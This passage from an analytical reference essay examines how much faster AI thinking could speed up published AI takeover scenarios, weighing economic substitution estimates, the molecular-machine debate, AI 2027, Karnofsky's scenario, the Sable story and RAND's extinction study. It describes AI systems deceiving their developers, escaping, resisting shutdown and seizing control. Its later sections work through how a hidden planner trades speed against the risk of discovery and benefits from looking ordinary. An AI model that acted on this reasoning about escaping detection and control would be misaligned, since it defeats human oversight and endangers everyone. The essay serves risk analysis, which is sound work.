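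Even a small increase in σ, from 0.5 to 0.8, raises the ceiling eightfold, although a planner with 100 times the thinking would reach only a third of the higher ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If physical inputs had a weight of one-tenth instead of one-half, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 10. The formula describes output per year with a fixed stock of machines, so it does not give the time needed to finish any particular plan.

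### What economists have measured

Most estimates concern labor and capital (machines and buildings), which only roughly correspond to thinking and physical inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review that finds an average of 0.3 and two recent studies that find 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. With equal weights, values from 0.3 to 0.7 imply ceilings between about 1.3 and 5.

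Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between the tasks that make up production. They treat published estimates as an upper limit because those include some switching between people and machines within a task. Computers provide further evidence that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computing could readily replace other inputs, that share would have risen.

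Jones and Tonetti's model still allows for new plans. It treats "till the soil" as one task that farmers have done by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, about 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This suggests that changing methods achieved far more than speeding up the old ones. The estimate is fragile because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". It also describes changes that took 73 years.

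When Jones and Tonetti run their model forward, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come much earlier than they project. In their fastest case, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, while the blog's author expects at least 30 percent. The disagreement is mostly about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, since the limit disappears once no task depends on people.

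*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models intelligence and physical production separately. A smarter controller can get more out of a car factory, but only up to the mechanical limits of the machines. In the main model, intelligence and physical production are complements (elasticity of substitution σ below 1), so the benefit of extra intelligence levels off. It would keep growing without limit if they were substitutes (σ above 1). The elasticity comes from manufacturing data on capital and labor, so the model illustrates the limit but does not measure it.

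Even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, a tiny effect compared with how fast computers improved. This fits the theory that bottlenecks limit the gains from faster computing, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies were slow to reorganize.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows how much such results depend on the inputs. In its example, computers take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The gap is this long because Bara assumes that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work, and that computing power grows by only 22 percent a year. If computing power doubled every year, computers would take over physical work after 27 years.

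**AI research.** Progress in AI depends on both thinking and computing hardware for experiments, so it can be used to test whether one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how strongly the companies shifted toward computing as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that limited hardware would not put a ceiling on the progress that more thinking could produce.

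Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models, so that experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. When they used the number of such experiments as the physical input, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 yearly observations therefore support either no ceiling or an absolute one, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. The data are also rough. For example, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training.

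Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives reasons to expect a fairly high elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. Researchers with unlimited time to think could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop them early. Over the past decade, the world could run fewer and fewer of the largest experiments. Progress should have slowed if only those experiments counted, but it did not. The note estimates an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling on the speedup at 32 times or more. It presents this estimate as a judgment informed by conversations with researchers.

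Forethought also notes that economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, probably because people invent methods that make better use of whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI systems might find these methods in days. That is plausible for AI research, where a new method is mostly new code, but a factory that changes its method usually needs different machines and has to wait for them.

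Tadepalli's October 2026 model uses a central value of 0.61 for the elasticity between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In 49 percent of his simulations, AI research accelerates without more hardware or people. He warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The model also leaves out the hardware needed for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied.

Nobody has measured the elasticity that a fast planner would face. According to Forethought, most studies cover cases in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas the change considered here is a factor of 100 or more. These studies cover changes in the number of workers, not in how fast or well they think. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that the elasticity may not be stable. For a single plan completed within a year or two, a value below 1 seems the safer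 assumption, because most new methods need equipment that takes time to install. Over a decade, the evidence doesn't rule out a value of 1 or more.

### The dispute over molecular machines

The most extreme way around slow factories would be to do without them. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, imagines a superintelligence that designs molecule-scale machines, gets existing companies and an unwitting helper to make the first ones, and then leaves the machines to multiply. Such a plan would need very little from the industries that make chips, robots and electrical transformers.

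The plan is fast only if the designs work almost the first time. *Contra EY*, named after Yudkowsky's initials, identifies this as an assumption he does not state, and objects to it step by step:

- Inventions with little earlier work behind them have taken people decades of trial and error. The Wright brothers needed four years to build an airplane that flew, and mass production took another 23. Faster projects, such as a jet fighter that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days, relied on decades of experience.
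- Until it has capable machines of its own, the AI depends on human hands for every experiment.
- Predicting the shape of a protein is much easier than designing a working machine. AlphaFold 2, the leading system in 2022, could not handle groups of proteins that work together.
- Replacing the experiments with simulation requires that a computer can model the relevant physics accurately and also quickly enough to be useful.
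- A failed attempt could alert people, who might then turn against every machine able to run the AI. An AI that wanted to survive would have to be careful, and care takes time.

The essay concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people. The history does not support that number, because the decades between the first airplane and mass production included long periods of thinking, fundraising and waiting for customers. The figure holds only if faster thinking would save none of this time. If thinking took up half of it, an AI that thinks at 100 times human speed would need about 15 years, and if thinking took up nine-tenths, it would need a little over three.

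Some critics used to argue, wrongly, that even a superintelligence might be unable to work out how proteins fold, and Yudkowsky notes that one hears this less since AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also weakened the limit that *Contra EY* mentions, because it predicts many structures that contain several molecules. But AlphaFold learned from a collection of past results, and no such collection exists for machines that nobody has ever made, so its success is weak evidence that an AI could skip the experiments here.

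Much of the dispute is about how many successive rounds of experiments would be needed. Yudkowsky's scenario requires the number to be close to one, while hundreds of rounds could take years. Neither side derives its number from an analysis of the engineering.

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) quote Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or something equally futuristic within a year or two. They complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult these technologies are to develop. They suggest that engineers study particular technologies on the assumption that a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts, are available to help. If these systems could develop a technology within a few years, smarter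 ones could too. Otherwise, the debate could turn to the specific abilities that would make the difference.

Until someone does this work, a short timeline for molecular machines remains possible but unsupported by any estimate. The step-by-step objections make success on the first attempt look unlikely, but they do not show that many years of experiments are needed.

### When a different plan does not help

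Switching plans saves no time on a step that every available plan shares. Forethought argues, optimistically, that hardware can hold up AI research only if every way of improving AI depends on it, so researchers need just one way that doesn't. For physical plans, whether a step can be avoided often depends on scale. Someone who needs a few more AI chips can rent them, buy them second-hand or outbid another buyer, but a plan that needs twice as many chips as the world has requires making new ones, which depends on ASML's lithography machines.

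Rules can add the same slow step to plans that could otherwise have avoided it. If one supplier takes time to check its customers, a planner can go to another, but if a rule requires all suppliers to check, the planner can avoid the wait only by finding a plan that doesn't use a supplier.

Quick routes can also be less reliable. In the factory example, if used equipment fails its trials, the opening is delayed to month 17.06 unless the company has ordered a spare set. With new equipment, the factory is certain to open at month 11.04. Used equipment is faster on average only if its chance of failure is below about 45 percent. A planner that must avoid a late finish might choose new equipment even when that chance is much lower.

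A planner that has to stay hidden can save time by trying several routes at once, but doing so raises its risk of discovery. Suppose each route takes six months, with a 30 percent chance of working and a 5 percent chance of attracting attention. Trying one route at a time takes an average of 20 months if nobody intervenes, and the chance that someone notices by the time one works is about 15 percent. Trying three at a time cuts the average to about nine months but raises the chance of discovery to about 20 percent, because the planner starts some routes it turns out not to need. These odds are invented, and real routes may share the same flaw, in which case running them together adds exposure without saving time.

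There may be more fast ways to destroy things than to build them. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the weak links that slow AI's benefits may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can break the whole chain. An attacker can choose the link it can reach fastest. But to stay in control afterward, an AI needs electricity, spare parts and repairs, so it has to keep most of the links working or replace them.

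## How much of the published takeover scenarios could be accelerated

Writers who describe how AI might take power end their stories at different points. In some, people lose control but go on working, and in others everybody dies. Three end points call for different slow steps:

- **Irreversible control:** People cannot take power back. The AI needs access, influence or force, but people can still run the power plants for it.
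- **Self-sufficient AI:** AI systems and machines can do without human labor, the condition whose date Cotra and Lee disputed. This takes a whole industry.
- **Human extinction:** Nobody survives. An AI that wants to outlast humanity has to be able to run without people by then.

An AI could reach irreversible control long before the other two. Stalin, for example, took over the Soviet Union during the 1920s through the Communist Party's offices, without having to build an industry first.

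### AI 2027

The most detailed timetable is in AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025. It follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In one, the company slows down and people keep control of the AI, although a small committee ends up with most of the power. The table shows the other ending, in which OpenBrain races on.

| Date | What happens | What it depends on |
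|---|---|---|
| March–August 2027 | AI overtakes the best human programmers, then the best AI researchers | Thinking, computing hardware |
| September–October 2027 | OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is working against it, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it | People |
| November–December 2027 | The AI builds a successor loyal to itself, which wins the trust of senior officials | Thinking, hardware, people |
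| 2028 | The AI directs workers in special economic zones, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Factories, labor, officials |
| 2029 | The US and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a shared successor, and the zones spread | Negotiators, factories |
| Early to mid-2030 | Factories expand into inhabited areas, and the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Industry, laboratories |

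In the AI 2027 scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control, nine months after the first superhuman programmer and 30 months before extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's co-writers, says the AI could move against people as early as 2030 because by then it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The post also says that Kokotajlo's median date for the rapid improvement in AI had slipped to 2028 by the time of publication.

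The story allows for bottlenecks. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of the AI work at about 50 times human speed, but they speed up research on algorithms only about 50-fold because they must wait for hardware to run experiments. By mid-2028, the AI has done a century of thinking in six months, or about 200 times human speed. The US drug regulator's approval process for new medicines is still "excruciatingly slow" in the story, and the robot economy would take about a year to double on its own.

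AI 2027's robot timetable looks too fast if the robots are humanoids. Output would have to double every two months to rise from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027 to a million a month by the end of 2028. They thought 1.5 to 3 million a *year* was achievable by the end of 2030. Their estimate leaves out the superintelligent managers, waived regulations and military urgency in AI 2027, but converting a car plant still takes months even with those. A million a month is easier to believe if it includes drones and simple wheeled robots, since manufacturers already made about 49 million of those in 2025.

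A slower build-up would postpone extinction in the story but might not change when people lose control. In December 2027, the AI's power depends on officials' trust rather than on robots. It decides against an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. If the factories took three years longer, the AI would have to keep that trust for three more years. Calling the loss of control irreversible in 2027 therefore assumes that nobody would withdraw their trust during that time.

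Joshua Clymer's 2025 story *How AI takeover might happen in 2 years* allows even less time, judging by its title. An industry that doubles every year only quadruples in two years. A takeover that fast would have to rely mostly on existing factories, laboratories and workers.

### Human-level AI in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives no durations. Karnofsky assumes AI systems roughly as capable as people, and argues that their numbers alone could make them dangerous. Suppose training such a system takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

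In his main scenario, the copies earn money and pay for more hardware, while companies and perhaps armies use them. The copies mostly behave well until they can obtain an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can operate without being shut down. They might recruit people to buy or rent it, or secretly use a company's servers. From there they build weapons and robots, infiltrate computer systems, or both, until they can overpower humanity.

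Making the copies is a digital step and could start at once, because the hardware already exists. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that the copies would be so useful so soon. Companies may not know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, and only some industries may have work for them. This is a good objection to predictions of a sudden jump in economic output, but it matters less if the copies organize themselves.

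Later stages depend more on people and industry. An ally has to agree to help, open an account and find a property, which could take weeks or months. Building enough military equipment to defeat the world's armies would take years at the speeds of past industrial expansions. Infiltrating the computers that control existing weapons could save most of that time. Karnofsky leaves open which approach the AI systems would need.

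### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable is an advanced reasoning model that a company named Galvanic has just finished training, according to SuperSummary. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the book offers the story only as an example, since nobody can know how events would go.

Sable gets better at its work when it runs on more machines in parallel, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It could therefore improve by getting access to computers that are already running, without waiting for a factory to build more.

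Yudkowsky and Soares place the loss of control very early. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, on the book's website, they call Galvanic's decision to continue despite warning signs "in a sense, the point of no return". They argue that it is too late once a superhuman AI with alien preferences has escaped. If they are right, the slow industrial steps all come after people have lost control, and affect only how long the rest of the takeover takes.

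They also think the rest could be quick. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow scenario, and that Sable could have skipped its expansion phase and become superintelligent directly. They compare this to the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world learned of the atomic bomb. But by then the Manhattan Project had been running for about three years and had employed more than 100,000 people. The bomb was sudden only to people who had not known about the project, so the example is better evidence that a long project can stay hidden than that a project can be short.

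*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that closing one route to takeover would not help in the long run. If people secured the internet and the laboratories that make DNA, a superintelligence might found a cult or buy robots for a secret laboratory. Defenders probably cannot close every route, but a cult needs time to recruit members and a laboratory needs equipment, so closing the quickest route could still delay a takeover by months or years.

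### Estimated accelerable shares

None of these writers estimates how much time faster thinking could save, so the ranges below are this reference's own rough estimates of the share of calendar time, in the story as told, that an even faster AI could save.

| Part of the scenario | Accelerable share | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, from the first superhuman programmer to the loss of control (9 months) | 20–60% | Much of the research is thinking, but experiments wait for hardware and people decide whether to continue |
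| AI 2027, from the loss of control to extinction (30 months) | 0–10% | The AI already thinks about 200 times as fast as people, so most of the time goes to factories, robots and officials |
| Cold Takes, up to the AI headquarters | 20–60% | AI systems working at about human speed have a lot to plan, but also wait for allies, accounts and property |
| Cold Takes, from the headquarters to the defeat of humanity | 10–60% | Low if they must build weapons, higher if infiltrating computers is enough |
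| Sable's expansion after its escape | 10–90% | Low if Sable needs laboratories and people, high if it can become superintelligent by thinking alone |

These ranges imply that even an infinitely fast AI would cut the 39 months of AI 2027 only to between 31 and 37. If 60 percent of a scenario's time could be accelerated, the whole scenario could run at most 2.5 times as fast. Only the top of Sable's range would allow a tenfold speedup.

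Fast thinking can make a large difference to a scenario even when the accelerable share is low. Suppose two of the 39 months are pure thinking at 50 times human speed. At human speed, the same thinking would take 100 months and the whole plan 137, so the accelerable share of that slower plan would be 73 percent. Fast thinking has already shortened the plan by a factor of 3.5, and thinking even faster could save at most two more months.

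### RAND's study of extinction

The research organization RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it on three cases:

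- **Nuclear war:** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Pathogens:** The team could not rule out extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. The AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
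- **Climate change:** Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems behind the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human maintainers. RAND researcher Michael Vermeer calls extinction immensely challenging to bring about, but thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He opposes shutting down AI development and supports research on AI safety.

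The study does not estimate how long any of this would take, but some of the requirements would clearly be slow to meet. At 10 million tonnes a year, chemical plants would need 30 years to make 300 million tonnes of the gases. The ability to operate without human maintainers may take longest to achieve. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's warning that, if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

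### An AI in control need not hurry

Critics of the study reply that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the country's army surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to do everything else, including causing human extinction. It could use any method and order people to build whatever it needed.

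This is a strong objection to treating RAND's results as reassurance about control. The study shows that killing everybody is hard, but that is little evidence of how hard it would be to rule them. But the Rotterdam example leaves out slow steps before and after the surrender. Germany had spent years building the forces that made its threat believable, and the occupation ended after five years because Allied armies defeated Germany. An AI would need similar strength, or willing officials, before it could give orders. It would then have to hold power until no outside force or uprising could remove it.

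The AI in AI 2027 waits unusually long before it betrays people, because every month gives it more power and makes success more certain. A takeover plan can therefore be long because the AI chooses to wait.

### Could the machines keep running?

An AI that destroys the economy before being able to replace it has a harder problem. Two members of an online forum debated whether such an AI could survive. The skeptic argued that without people, the electricity grid would fail within days, and chips and robots would stop working within weeks or months. The skeptic expected that an AI that had not already automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots.

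The other member proposed a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving a single human-level AI on a chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips reportedly last for decades, so the robots could collect more of both from abandoned buildings to run more copies of the AI. They could repair each other, build more robots from scrap and eventually make chips with machines that are slower but much simpler than today's. The skeptic, who had assumed that the AI depended on the grid, then agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

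The thought experiment makes survival seem possible, but it rests on generous assumptions. Today's leading models run on many linked chips, and nobody has shown that two robots could repair each other for years. Even if the number of robots doubled every year, it would take about 19 years to grow from two to a million. That delay would hardly matter if everyone were dead, but if thousands of people survived, as RAND thinks likely in most cases, they would have years to find and break the machines.

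### Slow compared with whom?

A slow step protects people only if they recognize the threat and respond before the step is finished. Suppose a step takes L months, looks harmless for the first v months, and its opponents then need R months to respond. They can stop it only if

v + R < L

A weapons factory that takes 12 months to build and passes for an ordinary factory for the first 11 leaves its opponents one month to respond. That is enough if they need two weeks, but not if they need three months. When the time they need is close to the time they have, a small saving can decide the outcome. If they need two weeks, an AI that finished the factory in 11 months would succeed, although it had saved only 8 percent of the time.

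Digital steps leave opponents the least time to respond. In the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, the thieves sent all their payment orders in one night, before the bank's staff noticed.

Finding out who is responsible for an attack can delay everything that follows. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials during a massive cyberattack. The participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it only after about a week of game time. The designers wrote that delay into the scenario, so it does not measure how long identification would take. But participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they could not safely choose one until they knew who was responsible.

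Participants in the exercise also thought the US had no detailed plan for such an attack and lacked the means to find compromised systems and shut them down. The government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information, and perhaps on AI companies for expertise. Defenders also have a critical path, which advance planning shortens. AI could speed up their analysis too, but officials would still have to meet and decide.

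A long step can be safer for an AI than a short one if it attracts little enough attention. Suppose, for illustration, that a 30-month project runs a 2 percent risk of discovery each month. Its total risk is about 45 percent, compared with 27 percent for a more conspicuous three-month project with a 10 percent monthly risk. If faster thinking cut the long project to 27 months, its risk would fall only to 42 percent. Halving the monthly risk instead would lower it to 26 percent, slightly below that of the short project. A planner with a long wait ahead may well gain more from looking ordinary than from thinking faster.

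In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI headquarters would legally belong to a person, and its growth might look like a successful business. If people realized early that AI systems were trying to defeat them, they could attack the few places that house most of the servers. But by the time the headquarters' purpose was clear, the AI systems might have enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack.

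Discovery is also not enough if people decide not to act. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence against the AI three months before the last chance to keep control, but the committee fears losing the race with China and lets the AI continue. The robot factories that follow are publicly visible for more than a year, but investors profit from them and governments want the weapons.
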